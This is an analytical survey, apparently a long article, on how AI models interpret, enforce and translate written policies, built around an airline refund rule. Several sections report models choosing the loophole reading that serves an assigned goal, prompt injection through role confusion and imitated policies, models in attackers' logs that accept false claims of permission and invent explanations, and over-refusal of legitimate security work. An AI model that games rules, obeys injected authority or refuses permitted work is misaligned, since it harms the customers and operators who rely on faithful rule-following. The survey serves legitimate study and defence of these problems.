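It is easy to reduce disagreement about a rule by rewriting it if its meaning is allowed to change. A rule that every answer satisfies would have an entropy of zero. The similarity term discourages changes in meaning, but it compares characters, and inserting "not" changes very few of them. The simpler version has no such term, only an instruction to keep the rule's intent. It rewrote a duty to minimise long-term risks for humanity as a duty to include an original song or rhyme that promotes safety.

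The revisions that He and colleagues selected are much better, and most of their seven annotators thought the meaning had not changed substantially. But one revision turned a duty to "discourage and oppose" torture into a ban on promoting or condoning it. A neutral history of torture satisfies the new rule but arguably not the old one. The new rule demands less, which may be why the readers agree more about it.

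### Models that choose the convenient reading

A model with its own goal can choose whichever reading of an ambiguous rule serves that goal. *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin, 2025) tested this by giving models a goal that conflicted with a user's ambiguous request.

In one scenario, the model holds a stock of objects, such as gold rings, and is told to keep as many as possible but to hand them over on request. The user then asks for "some". Llama-3.1-70B gave exactly one object in 318 of 480 trials. Gemini 2.0 Flash also typically gave one, even from a stock of 10,000, while GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the Qwen models usually gave more. When asked separately what the user wanted, all the larger models answered "more than one" every time, so Llama and Gemini had not simply misunderstood "some".

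Another scenario used scope ambiguity in the rules of a card game. The model had to collect as many points as possible, and each rule had the form "*A* and *B* or *C*". Choi and colleagues paired every case with one in which the points for the two groupings were swapped. On a scale from 0 (always the grouping with fewer points) to 100 (always the one with more), a model that always groups the words the same way would score 50. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 69.8, Gemini 59.7, GPT-4o 55.3 and Qwen-2.5-72B 54.0. The score of Llama-3.1-70B, which exploited "some" the most, did not differ significantly from 50. A model would score about the same as Claude if it chose the grouping for its points about 40% of the time and otherwise stuck to one grouping.

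A version with tax rules gave similar results, and Qwen-2.5-72B was the most aggressive at lowering the client's bill. But this version is harder to interpret, because several models predicted that the government would prefer the client to pay less, for example because high rates might reduce revenue. For those models, lowering the bill did not conflict with the government's presumed intent.

The models often pointed out the ambiguity in their written reasoning. In one trial, Llama wrote that "some" usually implies a small, unspecific quantity, then chose one as the smallest quantity that would satisfy the request. In a card game, Claude worked out that it had earned 10 points, then looked for a valid interpretation that would give it 90. It listed both groupings and argued for the one that gave it more points. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that written reasoning may not describe how a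 model reached its answer, but these examples are hard to explain as accidental misreadings.

The models were also roughly following their instructions. The experiment therefore shows less about selfish models than about how operators' goals can influence a model's interpretation of a rule. Under the same written policy, the airline's refund agent may count the 24 hours from the first purchase if it is told to keep costs down, or from the latest change if it is rewarded for customer ratings.

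All of these models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the rates may not hold for current ones. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a model trains against the rules. They built simulations of 32 real regulations, removed the amendments that had later closed known loopholes, and trained a model by reinforcement learning to score well under the old rules, without asking it to look for loopholes. Its strategies matched 61.25% of the missing amendments. Repeated sampling from the model before this training matched 53.75%, so the training added fairly little, perhaps because the model had already read about some of these loopholes.

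### What tighter drafting can do

Writing clearer rules works for ambiguous terms. The airline could add: "Booking means the first purchase of the ticket, and later changes do not restart the 24 hours." That would remove the second reading for every customer. Cao recommends this kind of repair over fixing individual cases. The maintainers of τ²-bench instead kept the policy unchanged and revised the instructions or expected answers of particular tasks. As a result, one task now permits the upgrade-then-change manoeuvre and another forbids it, under the same clause.

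But each repair makes the policy longer and often adds an exception. In *SafePyramid*, models that read the whole policy did much worse once it contained exceptions and conditional rules. A definition that removes a doubtful reading can therefore cause new errors in cases that were previously clear. The definition helps only if the executor applies the longer text correctly.

Definitions are also less effective against vagueness. Gur-Arieh and colleagues point out that a rubric may define "harmful content" clearly and still leave many cases in which nobody can say whether the content is harmful enough to remove. The airline can replace "cancelled" with "cancelled or delayed by more than six hours", which gives a definite answer in nearly every case, but that answer can still fail to fit the reason for the rule. A passenger who misses a funeral because of a five-hour delay gets nothing, while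 one who barely noticed a seven-hour delay gets a full refund.

That reason usually goes unstated, and people looking for loopholes can exploit this. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, the system added a written patch to the rules after each successful exploit. In five simulations of 100 rounds, the model kept finding loopholes, although its best scores mostly came early. Later strategies often reused an earlier mechanism in a form that complied with the wording of the patches. The airline would have the same trouble if it banned "changes made only to obtain a refund", because a customer could give another reason. Asking the model to check its own strategies helped little, since it flagged only 37% of the loopholes it had found. These were simulations scored by a language model, so they demonstrate a mechanism but don't predict how often it would succeed against a real institution.

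The airline could state the purpose in the policy, for example that the 24-hour period exists so customers can correct mistakes. This would help with the customer who changes an old ticket to get a refund. But the executor would then have to decide when the purpose overrides the wording, which is the same choice between the broad and narrow canons.

### Who should hold the discretion

Sometimes policy writers want to leave room for judgement. An airline might allow refunds "in exceptional circumstances" because it cannot list them all in advance. He et al. accept that broad standards can be a sensible answer to an uncertain future, but think they are risky where no institution checks how a model applies them.

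Gur-Arieh and colleagues go further and object to treating disagreement as noise. When judges differ over what benefits humanity, they argue, applying the rule requires a moral choice on which reasonable people differ. Agreement among models would only conceal that choice. They cite an American insurance case that depended on whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping". Judge Kevin Newsom asked ChatGPT for the word's ordinary meaning. The model answered with an unqualified yes, but gave the opposite answer under other prompts. A court has to give reasons for the reading it picks, and the losing side can appeal.

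The objection is convincing for moral principles but weaker for "booking". Hardly anyone benefits from leaving that word ambiguous, and a customer is entitled to know when the 24 hours start. Whoever owns the refund policy at the airline should decide this once and write the answer into the policy. Neither the model nor the company that trained it has the standing to decide, and an agent with a cost target has a reason to choose the reading that saves money, even if it is a bad one.

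Applying vague terms takes continuing discretion because new borderline cases keep arriving. The model can handle the clear cases and pass the rest to an employee who is authorized to grant refunds, records the reasons for each decision and can be overruled on appeal. Those decisions can then guide later ones. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest asking a model whether a new case is more like an example that people allowed or one that they prohibited. If paraphrases of the policy produce conflicting verdicts, the case can go to the policy's writers, as it does in a moderation system that Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe. The writers can then decide the case and clarify the text.

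This takes staff time. If 1% of a million yearly refund requests are borderline, the airline has 10,000 to decide, or about 40 per working day. It might reasonably let the model decide requests for cheap tickets and have employees review a sample of those decisions. For expensive tickets, it should hold the payment until a person has decided, since a late refund is easier to put right than a mistaken one.

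## When untrusted text claims the authority of a rule

A customer who can't find a loophole in the airline's refund rule can try to add something to the rule, for example by claiming that a supervisor has already approved the refund. A conventional booking program would ignore this claim because it looks up approvals in a table that only supervisors can change. A refund agent built on a language model receives the airline's policy, the customer's message and the output of its tools as one sequence of tokens, and it has to infer which parts to obey.

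Developers surround each part of the model's input with tags that mark its source, such as the system, the user or a tool. Ordinary software adds these tags, so a customer normally can't write genuine ones. But the model processes the tags as tokens, like the rest of the input. It has learned in training that it should usually obey text inside certain tags, and it may have learned the same about text with a certain tone, vocabulary or layout. When the tags conflict with these other cues, the model may not go by the tags.

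### How a model infers the source of a text

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured which source a text is assigned to in a model's activations. They put identical passages of web text inside different tags and trained linear probes to predict the tags from the activations. Because only the tags differed, the probes could learn only their effect. The researchers then put real messages from chatbot users inside the tags for tool output. In four open-weight models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, the probes still gave a probability of 76% to 88% that the text came from the user, and at most 20% that it came from a tool.

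This confusion predicted which attacks would work. The researchers made 1,000 attempts to get an agent to leak a file, keeping the injected command the same and varying the text around it. Attempts succeeded 2% of the time when the command registered least as user text, and 70% when it registered most. The surrounding text may also have made the command more persuasive in other ways, so the confusion may not explain the whole difference.

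The probes also suggest that a long policy loses authority towards its end. The further a token was from the start of the input, the less it registered as system text, and inserting extra system tags did not change this. A clause on the last page of the refund policy might therefore carry less weight than one on the first page, although Ye and colleagues did not test this with real policies.

### Imitated policies

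In 2025, the security firm HiddenLayer found that text written to look like a policy could override the built-in rules of models from all the major vendors, according to SecurityWeek's *All Major Gen-AI Models Vulnerable to ‘Policy Puppetry’ Prompt Injection Attack*.

Current models resist most fixed attack templates. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, made about 47,000 attempts with six templates against each of two models. An attempt counted as a success only if at least four of five judge models rated the answer harmful. The templates succeeded in 0.17% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.04% against Claude Fable 5. None of the six templates imitated a policy, so these results are only indirect evidence about attacks that do.

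Persuasion in ordinary language worked more often. Franco had a model rewrite 7,826 harmful requests using techniques such as appeals to authority, and sent each rewrite once. The rewrites succeeded 0.42% of the time against Claude Fable 5, 3.00% against Claude Opus 4.8 and 7.63% against Claude Fable 5.1. Claude Fable 5.1 is the newest of the three, so a later model isn't always more robust, though Franco also used a newer attacker model against it. Developers can train a model to recognise a known template, but a claim of authority in plain words has no fixed form.

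### Claims of permission in attackers' logs

Cisco's threat-intelligence group, Talos, reported in August 2026 on prompt logs from people who had used AI for malicious or doubtful purposes. The attackers had accidentally exposed the logs online, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics*. Talos found that most of the time, the users claimed to have permission and the models complied. It found no sophisticated encoding or trickery.

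In one log, a model objected to a bulk email campaign because the recipients seemed to have no connection with the sender. The sender then claimed that the recipients were former users of its website. The model accepted this and made up an explanation for why some of the datasets had other companies' names.

In other logs, models asked for proof, such as a written description of what the user was allowed to test, but they did so inconsistently. One operator was asked for written authorisation in one conversation, while in others a short claim of ownership was enough. Even when a user provides a document in the chat, the model has to judge whether it is genuine.

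No success rate can be calculated from these logs, because Talos describes selected cases and doesn't report how many logs it has, how many requests claimed permission, or how many of those the models refused. The sample includes only people careless enough to expose their logs, and Talos would have had little to write about an attacker who gave up after one refusal. Some users may also have had the permission they claimed, since Talos often couldn't tell security researchers from people posing as them. But the logs do show that false claims work on deployed products as well as in laboratory tests.

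### What a claim is worth

How much a claim of permission should influence the model depends on who makes such claims:

odds(permission | claim) = odds(permission) × *P*(claim | permission) / *P*(claim | no permission)

Suppose 95% of the people who ask for help with a certain security task have permission, so the odds are 19 to 1. If half of them mention it and a tenth of the others pretend to have it, people with permission are five times as likely to make the claim, and it raises the odds to 95 to 1. But the claim takes no effort to make. Once everyone without permission makes it, people with permission are only half as likely as the others to do so, and the claim lowers the odds to 9.5 to 1, even for people who make it honestly.

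Some models seem to treat claims as suspicious. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,390 requests from an American college competition in which students defend computer networks against professional attackers. All the requests were legitimate, but three models from 2024 refused or gave only vague help in 12.2% of cases. The rate was 43.8% for requests about hardening a system against attack.

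The models refused 21.8% of requests in which students mentioned their permission, compared with 11.6% of the others. When the researchers reworded the refused requests to leave the permission out, the rate fell to 13.7%. Some of that drop may be jitter, and the rates imply that only about 140 requests mentioned permission. Still, the models had only the wording to distinguish the students' true claims from the attackers' false ones in the Talos logs, and the wording can be identical whether a claim is true or false.

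### Ranking instructions by source

Developers try to train models to rank instructions by their source, which is called an instruction hierarchy. According to *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), Wallace and colleagues first trained a three-level version into GPT-3.5 in 2024. OpenAI's current ranking puts the system first, followed by the application's developer, the user and the output of tools.

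Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define the ranking with sets. Let *B*₀ be all possible answers and *C*ᵢ the answers that satisfy the instructions of source *i*, starting with the highest. Then

*B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ ∩ *C*ᵢ if that set is not empty, and *B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ otherwise

Each source can narrow the choice further but cannot restore an answer that a higher source has excluded. If the airline forbids a refund, the agent ignores a customer's instruction to pay it anyway, but follows an instruction to reply in Turkish because that doesn't conflict with the airline's rules.

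To train this behaviour, Guo and colleagues at OpenAI first write a simple high-priority instruction, such as never to reveal a certain PIN, and a short program that checks whether an answer obeys it. They leave the lower-priority message blank. An attacker model fills in the blank, trying several versions against the model as it trains. The program then grades the model's answers, and reinforcement learning rewards the ones that pass. The tasks are deliberately easy so that a failure reflects prioritising the wrong instruction rather than a lack of ability.

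A model could score well on many such tasks by refusing everything that mentions a password, so the researchers include requests that look forbidden but are allowed, and count refusing them as a failure. When they left these requests out, average robustness rose from 94.1% to 95.7%, but helpfulness on safety-related conversations fell from 77.3% to 61.3%.

*Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) builds its examples by splitting existing tasks with checkable answers into system and user instructions, then rewriting some so that the two conflict. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) takes two text-processing instructions and has a program carry out each one, which produces a preferred and a rejected answer without a human or a judge model.

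### How well the ranking holds

Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini, raising its average robustness on 16 tests from 84.1% to 94.1%. They also paid 127 people to attack the model and refine their attacks. The attackers succeeded on 36.2% of tasks before the training and 11.7% afterwards, despite averaging more attempts per task (52, up from 33). Adding a second model to check the answers lowered the rate to 7.1%. But when the researchers trained an attacker model against the finished version, its success rate kept climbing.

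*IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations on 2,323 conflicts between higher- and lower-ranked instructions. The researchers work for HiddenLayer, which sells AI security products. The table gives the percentage of conflicts in which a model followed the higher-ranked instruction, averaged over types of instruction.

| Model | System against user | User against tool output |
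|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3 | 97.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1 | 100.0 |
| Grok 4.20 | 92.7 | 61.2 |
| GLM 5 | 86.3 | 71.9 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 60.4 | 5.4 |
| Average of all 32 | 84.6 | 69.6 |

Claude Opus 4.6's perfect score shows that training can get a model to resist every injection in a fixed set, but not how the model would do against an attacker who adapts to it, as Gray Swan's attacker did in Anthropic's tests.

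The average model resisted 80.3% of injected instructions to disclose information but only 49.8% of those that changed the format or language of the answer. If models ranked instructions purely by source, content wouldn't matter, so they apparently react partly to how dangerous an instruction looks. This fits the view of Ye and colleagues that current defences mostly recognise familiar attacks and don't reliably identify who is speaking. An instruction that looks harmless but matters to the airline, such as one to leave the fee out of a summary, could get past such a defence.

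Organisations may also need more than four ranks. At the airline, head office can overrule a regional manager, who can overrule a shift supervisor. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents*, labelled instructions with up to 12 levels of privilege and did not disguise the conflicts. The best models passed fewer than half the tasks, and GPT-5.4 passed about 40%. As in OpenAI's test of gpt-oss-safeguard, one mistake fails the whole task, so the models may have handled most single instructions correctly. More worryingly, writing the same ranks in a different notation lowered the scores of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 by over eight points.

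A model that has learned a ranking of sources therefore only tends to follow it. Training makes the right priority more likely in cases that resemble the examples, but the network has no step that compares two sources and discards the lower-ranked one. A separate signal marking the source of each token doesn't necessarily help much either. In *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, such a signal mainly changed how readily the model refused and had less effect on how accurately it resolved conflicts.

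Even a perfect ranking of instructions wouldn't establish whether the supervisor approved the refund. If the policy allows refunds that a supervisor has approved, a customer who claims to have approval isn't contradicting the policy. The customer is asserting a fact, and the ranking only determines which instruction to follow.

### Checking permission outside the model

A program can check the airline's own records for the approval before it releases the payment, so the customer's claim is irrelevant. This requires trusted evidence, here a record that customers cannot edit.

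A model adds little when permissions are already machine-readable. In *Same Operation, Different Permission*, Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models 1,215 access requests with the policies and records needed to decide them, and used conventional policy engines to determine the correct answers. Qwen3.5-27B got 99.1% right, with one wrong approval and ten wrong denials. Adding gpt-oss-safeguard as a second reviewer removed the wrong approval but blocked another 171 legitimate requests, reducing the share approved from 98.7% to 76.4%.

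The result of the check also has to reach whatever acts on it. In *Silence Is Endorsement*, Hu (2026) had models approve or refuse an agent's risky actions, each with a note claiming that somebody had authorised the action. When Hu removed the warning that the claim was unverified, approvals by DeepSeek-V4-Flash rose from 6% to 98.5%. Ordinary processing can also remove the warning. Five models that condensed such notes for an agent's memory lost it in 36% to 90% of cases.

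Telling the approving models to reject unverified claims worked for some, but others still accepted the claims or began to refuse legitimate requests. Most of the models were small and fairly old. Hu recommends attaching the verification status to the claim as structured data, so that it survives every summary. A program can then block any action based on a claim that isn't marked as verified, without relying on a model to notice the warning.

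AI companies now check some permissions this way for security professionals. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program relaxes the safeguards on certain Claude models for three tiers of approved users. Individuals must show a government photo ID and can join only the lowest tier, for defensive work. Penetration testers, whom companies hire to attack their own systems, need evidence such as a professional accreditation. OpenAI runs a similar programme, Daybreak, with identity checks and hardware security keys.

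These checks also have drawbacks. Anthropic aims to decide within two days for the lowest tier and two weeks for the second, but reviews for the second currently take longer because of high demand. A defender in the middle of an attack can't wait that long. Approved users may still be refused by mistake, since classifiers continue to check each request.

Verifying who someone is doesn't show what they intend. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) distinguishes whether an action follows the rules, which a program can check exactly, from whether it matches the user's intent, which can only be estimated. A verified account may also be used by someone other than its owner. Axios reports that some of the attackers in the Talos study seemed to be using stolen company accounts. To limit this risk, Anthropic requires organisations in its programme to use multi-factor authentication and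 replace their access keys at least every seven days.

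## Translating a written policy into code or logic

The airline's payment program can check for a supervisor's approval only if the approval rule is in a form it can run. Most policies start as prose, so a person or a model has to translate them first. Unlike a policy reader, the translator interprets the prose only once, and the airline can inspect the result before using it.

### What a policy engine does

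A policy engine is a program that takes a request and a set of coded rules and returns "allow" or "deny". The request specifies who wants to do what to which object, and any circumstances the rules refer to, such as the time. Two common languages for such rules are Rego and Cedar. Rego is the language of Open Policy Agent, an open-source engine that many server-management tools support. Cedar comes from Amazon Web Services.

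A Cedar policy consists of "permit" and "forbid" rules. The engine allows a request only if at least one permit rule matches it and no forbid rule does, so it denies any request that no rule matches. Cedar can also check the rules against a schema, a list of the users, actions, objects and attributes that rules may refer to. Rego leaves the default decision to the policy's author. If the author sets no default and no rule applies, the result is "undefined", which the calling program may treat as permission.

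### The refund rule as code

Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy (2026), in *Prose2Policy (P2P)*, describe a pipeline that turns written access rules into Rego. The refund rule would go through it roughly like this:

1. **Find the rule.** A language model picks out the sentences that state who may do what, resolves pronouns and splits compound sentences.
2. **Name its parts.** The model extracts the decision (allow), the subject (the refund assistant), the action (refund), the resource (a ticket) and the conditions. The conditions become two predicates, yes-or-no tests that the engine can apply: the airline cancelled the flight, and the customer asked within 24 hours of booking.
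3. **Check the names.** A program compares them with a schema of the terms that the airline's systems use.
4. **Write the formal rule.** The model turns the extracted parts into code.
5. **Compile it.** The engine's own tools check that the code is well formed, and a style checker looks for bad habits.
6. **Generate tests.** A positive test is a request that the rule should allow, and a negative test is one that it should deny.

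In Cedar, the finished rule could look like this, with the 24 hours in minutes:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"refund", resource)
when { resource.cancelledByAirline || context.minutesSinceBooking <= 1440 };
```

The two vertical bars mean "or". Now suppose the airline's prose had read: "We refund cancelled flights and requests made within 24 hours of booking." That sentence lists two kinds of refund, so the code still needs "or", but a literal translation would use "and", which Cedar writes as `&&`:

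```
permit (principal, action == Action::"refund", resource)
when { resource.cancelledByAirline && context.minutesSinceBooking <= 1440 };
```

This version compiles too, because both lines are grammatical and use the same names. Their verdicts differ in two of the four possible cases:

| Airline cancelled the flight? | Customer asks after | With "or" | With "and" |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 10 hours | allow | allow |
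| yes | 4 days | allow | deny |
| no | 10 hours | allow | deny |
| no | 4 days | deny | deny |

A formal rule, like a guard, is sound if it allows nothing the policy forbids, and complete if it allows everything the policy is meant to allow. The "and" version is sound but incomplete, since it never pays an improper refund but denies refunds to some customers who are entitled to them. A version that omitted the 24-hour limit would be complete but unsound. Tests don't necessarily reveal the mistake. If the generator writes a positive test that satisfies every condition and a negative test that violates every condition, the tests cover only the first and last rows of the table, and the wrong code passes both.

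Vatsa, Shome and colleagues (2026), in *AutoCedar*, give a similar example from a music app. One sentence lets band members download a track, and a second reads "the producer may also download any track". The second sentence probably gives the producer a separate right to download. But a translator could read it as narrowing the first, so that only a producer who belongs to the band may download.

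Their example also shows how the names can be wrong. If the schema only gives some users the role "band member", members of any band can download the album. The schema has to link each album to its band to express the intended rule. Checking the code against the schema cannot reveal this error, because the code uses the schema correctly. The airline would have the same problem if its rule required the person asking to be "a customer" rather than the customer who bought that ticket.

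### How often the Rego is right

Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy gave Prose2Policy 485 access-control statements from a standard dataset. The system accepted 389 of them as clear rules, and the code for 371 (95.3%) of those compiled. Of these 371 policies, 305 (82.2%) passed their positive tests and 367 (98.9%) passed their negative tests.

Much of the difference between the two rates comes from denying by default. A rule passes a positive test only if it matches the request and all its conditions hold, but it passes a negative test if any one condition fails. A rule with a misspelled field name, which can never match anything, would fail every positive test and pass every negative one. The 98.9% rate is therefore weak evidence that the rules are strict in the right places.

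Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy attribute most of the positive failures to the test generator, which has trouble with nested conditions and with time limits such as the airline's 24 hours. When fixed rules rather than a language model generated the tests, the positive pass rate was only 62.1%, which suggests that the rate depends heavily on how the tests are made.

The tests can also miss extraction errors, because the system derives them from the same extracted parts as the code. If the model overlooks "within 24 hours" when it extracts the conditions, the limit is missing from both the code and the tests, so the code still passes.

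The follow-up paper, Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy (2026), in *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies*, lists four mistakes that a compiler does not detect:

- The code contains no active rule for a prohibition. The engine still denies by default, so this does no harm until another rule permits the action.
- A qualifier such as "for their team" disappears, and the rule becomes too broad.
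- A particular person becomes a role, so that "the assigned nurse" turns into any nurse.
- The code sets no default, and the engine returns "undefined" where it should deny.

In the follow-up, the researchers tested an improved pipeline against a single prompt to the same Claude model on 372 statements. The pipeline's code compiled and passed the style check and both kinds of test for 50.3% of the statements, compared with 15.3% for the single prompt. Most of that gap arose because the pipeline produced code for 206 statements and the single prompt for only 77. On the 77 statements that both translated, the pipeline passed every check 90.9% of the time and the single prompt 74.0%.

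The improved pipeline also repairs its tests, which makes the pass rates harder to interpret. It reads the conditions in the generated code and adds any missing ones to the positive test, so that the request satisfies the rule. With the "and" version of the refund rule, it could add a cancelled flight to a test that mentioned only a request after ten hours. That test, the only one that could have exposed the error, would then pass. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy acknowledge that their measure of correctness doesn't establish that the code means the same as the prose.

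To test whether translation preserves meaning, Vatsa and colleagues built 200 cases, each with a written requirement, a schema and a correct Cedar policy. They used a solver to check whether each generated policy allowed exactly the same requests as the correct one. When GPT-6-Luna wrote the policies directly, 132 matched (66.0%). With their own system, in which a reviewer approves the meaning of each requirement before the model writes any policy, 178 matched (89.0%). A model had written the requirements from precise specifications, so real policies are probably harder to translate.

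The task is even harder when the model must also invent the schema. For requirements from a medical-records system, the model's directly generated schema could express 189 of 208 test requests, but its policy decided only 51 of those correctly. The schema's generic resources and broad actions let it describe most requests but lost many of the distinctions needed to decide them.

### From agent instructions to Cedar

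Mondl and Maisel start from an agent's instructions, the definitions of its tools and any written policy. A program derives the Cedar schema from the tool definitions. A language model then proposes rules, and two critics check them. The "hard" critic is ordinary software that looks for syntax errors, contradictions, names missing from the schema and rules that have no effect. The "soft" critic is a language model that compares the rules with the original text. The model that proposed the rules then revises them in response to both critics.

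Mondl and Maisel tested the result on MedAgentBench, a benchmark for agents that work with electronic medical records. The benchmark has no safety policy, so they used an 88-rule policy from *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026). Hong and colleagues had coded guardrails for 23 of those rules by hand. Mondl and Maisel report that their pipeline covers more of the policy but give no count. Their published Cedar files draw on 17 of the policy's numbered clauses, some of which contain several requirements.

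The evidence for the wider coverage is a comparison of recorded agent runs. The table's third column shows the percentage of runs that violated at least one of the 23 hand-coded rules, and the fourth shows the percentage that the Cedar rules blocked. The agent used either raw web requests or tools with defined inputs, and the hand-coded guardrails were active in some runs.

| Tasks | Agent's tools | Broke a hand-coded rule | Blocked by Cedar |
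|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | raw requests | 39.0 | 30.3 |
| Ordinary | defined tools | 23.0 | 57.7 |
| Ordinary | defined tools and guardrails | 0.0 | 55.7 |
| Adversarial | raw requests | 78.0 | 72.0 |
| Adversarial | defined tools | 62.0 | 82.0 |
| Adversarial | defined tools and guardrails | 0.0 | 85.7 |

Cedar's rate is lower in both rows for raw requests, although Mondl and Maisel describe it as consistently higher. The rows with guardrails are better evidence. There, the Cedar rules blocked over half of the ordinary runs that broke no hand-coded rule, so they must enforce something the hand-coded rules do not.

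A block rate alone doesn't show whether a policy covers more or blocks too much. In the ordinary tasks, the Cedar rules blocked 253 of the 259 runs in which the agent tried to write to a patient's record. A rule against all writing would have blocked all 259. The two rules that fired most often require the agent to restate the patient's identity and get the user's confirmation before it writes. The written policy also requires this, so many of the blocks may be correct, but the experiment didn't test whether an agent could still do its job under these rules.

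To make the comparison fair, Mondl and Maisel had another model copy additional constraints from the program code that Hong and colleagues had written. Of the 29 Cedar rules that blocked something, 15 came from the written policy and 14 from that code.

The published files also record a mistranslation. Under the written policy, an agent may mark an order as urgent only if the user asks. According to a comment in the code, an earlier version of the rule blocked urgent orders even when the user had asked for them.

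### From governance documents to rules

Laws and ethical frameworks are more abstract than an airline's refund policy, which was written for the people who apply it. *Executable Governance for AI* (Datla, Vurity and colleagues, 2025) applies a pipeline called Policy-to-Tests to parts of the EU's AI Act, the risk-management framework of the US standards agency NIST, the American health-privacy rule HIPAA and Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard.

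The pipeline splits each document into paragraphs and selects the ones that seem to contain duties or prohibitions. A language model turns them into records with fixed fields, including who must comply, under which conditions, with which exceptions, and what evidence would show compliance. Another model checks the records for faults, and a third repairs them. Engineers can then convert the resulting rules to Rego or another format. Processing all the documents cost about $20, while Datla and colleagues estimate that experienced annotators would need five to eight minutes per rule.

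For comparison, two people independently extracted rules from each passage, and a senior reviewer settled their disagreements. The pipeline was fairly good at finding the right passages. Its F1 score ranged from 0.75 to 0.84, and the share of relevant passages it found ranged from 55% in the AI Act to 76% in HIPAA. But the contents of its records were much less similar to the human versions, with an average field similarity between 0.24 and 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1.

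Datla and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the rules align closely with the human ones. Missed passages may lower the similarity score, but they can't explain most of the shortfall, because in a separate comparison a version based on GPT-5-mini found 94% of the passages and still scored only 0.39. Its conditions were less similar to the human ones (0.43) than its requirements were (0.56). For the refund rule, this would mean that the pipeline usually detects that the airline has a rule about refunds but often gets the 24 hours or the cancellation wrong. The scores may be too low, since a model rated the similarity of most fields and the annotators agreed only moderately on some of them.

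Datla and colleagues list several recurring errors, including dropped qualifiers, exceptions inside exceptions, and conditions that appear outside the passage. The pipeline can also blur "may", "should" and "shall", which turns advice into a duty or the reverse. Removing duplicates can change the meaning too. The pipeline merged two duties from the AI Act. The first is to verify and document that other data would not suffice for detecting bias, and the second is to explain in the records of processing why sensitive data was necessary. The researchers regard these as a single obligation, but a company could satisfy the first with an internal memo that is not part of those records.

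Imperfect rules can still be useful. Datla and colleagues chose three of the HIPAA rules that can be checked from a chatbot's answers and added them to an assistant as output filters. They tested the assistant on 60 prompts, two-thirds of them disguised or written to provoke violations. A language model judged the answers, and the share that broke a rule fell from 34% to 5% with the filters.

### How far the code depends on the wording

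If a lawyer rewords the refund policy without changing the rules, the airline should get equivalent code. Habib, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *TEXT2NGAC* with a system that translates sentences into NGAC, a NIST standard that represents a policy as a graph. Links in the graph connect groups of users to the resources they may or may not use. The system rewrites unclear sentences, then has one model classify and extract each rule. If that model is unsure, the system consults several others. Finally, it checks the graph for inconsistencies.

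Given the original wording of four requirement documents, the system extracted 97.3% to 99.6% of the sentences exactly as human annotators had. Its errors were rare but could matter. For example, it misread an instruction for health-care staff to enter a patient's ID number "and then enter or edit demographic information" as permission to edit the ID number, although another sentence in the document prohibits editing it.

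To test other wordings, Habib and colleagues had one model paraphrase 40 sentences from each of three documents and another discard the paraphrases that changed the meaning. Strict scoring required the output to match the expected rule exactly, while semantic scoring also accepted a synonym for the action or another name for the same thing. The table shows the drop in accuracy on the paraphrases, in percentage points.

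| System and document | Sentences | Strict | Semantic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model, medical records | 36 | 50.0 | 19.4 |
| Single model, conference management | 38 | 42.1 | 18.4 |
| Single model, course registration | 36 | 36.1 | 13.9 |
| Full pipeline, conference management | 38 | 26.3 | 7.9 |

So at least half of the apparent damage comes from strict scoring. If a paraphrase replaces "send" with "submit", the system copies the new verb, as instructed, and its output no longer matches the answer key. The strict score still matters for security, because an engine also compares names literally. If an action is named "refund" in the booking system and "reimburse" in the rule, the rule never applies unless another step maps one name to the other. A permit rule that never applies causes legitimate requests to be denied, and a forbid rule that never applies fails to block anything.

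The full pipeline's 7.9-point drop amounts to three sentences, from 19 correct out of 38 to 16. Its 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 21.1 points to a gain of 5.3, so the experiment can't show whether the full pipeline is sensitive to wording. The system tested was also weaker than the one behind the headline figures. Even on the original wording, it got only half of the 38 sentences right under semantic scoring, whereas the headline accuracy for that document was 98.1% under strict scoring. The test used fewer models, and Habib and colleagues warn that providers had changed some of them in the meantime.

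Researchers in mathematics have studied the same problem because they use models to translate theorems into languages such as Lean, in which a computer can check proofs. In an early experiment, *Evaluating Autoformalization Robustness via Semantically Similar Paraphrasing* (Moore and Shah, 2025) found that paraphrasing undergraduate theorems raised the share of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's translations that compiled on the first try from 37.5% to as much as 47.2%, but lowered GPT-4o-mini's from 9.7% to about 7%. Both models are now old, and the paraphrases were translated back from the formal version of each theorem, which may have made them easier to formalize than ordinary mathematical prose.

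Feng, Lou and Sharma (2026), in *Characterizing Paraphrase-Induced Failures in Lean 4 Autoformalization*, made much smaller changes. They wrote 60 fixed rewording rules, such as replacing "if … then" with "whenever", and applied them to theorems without touching the formulas. The models gave equivalent translations before and after the change in only 19% to 56% of cases. In most of the other cases, at least one of the two translations didn't compile. When both compiled, they usually meant the same. (The exact rates are doubtful. Both translations compiled in only 7% to 21% of cases, which by the paper's definition should be an upper limit on the share that were equivalent.)

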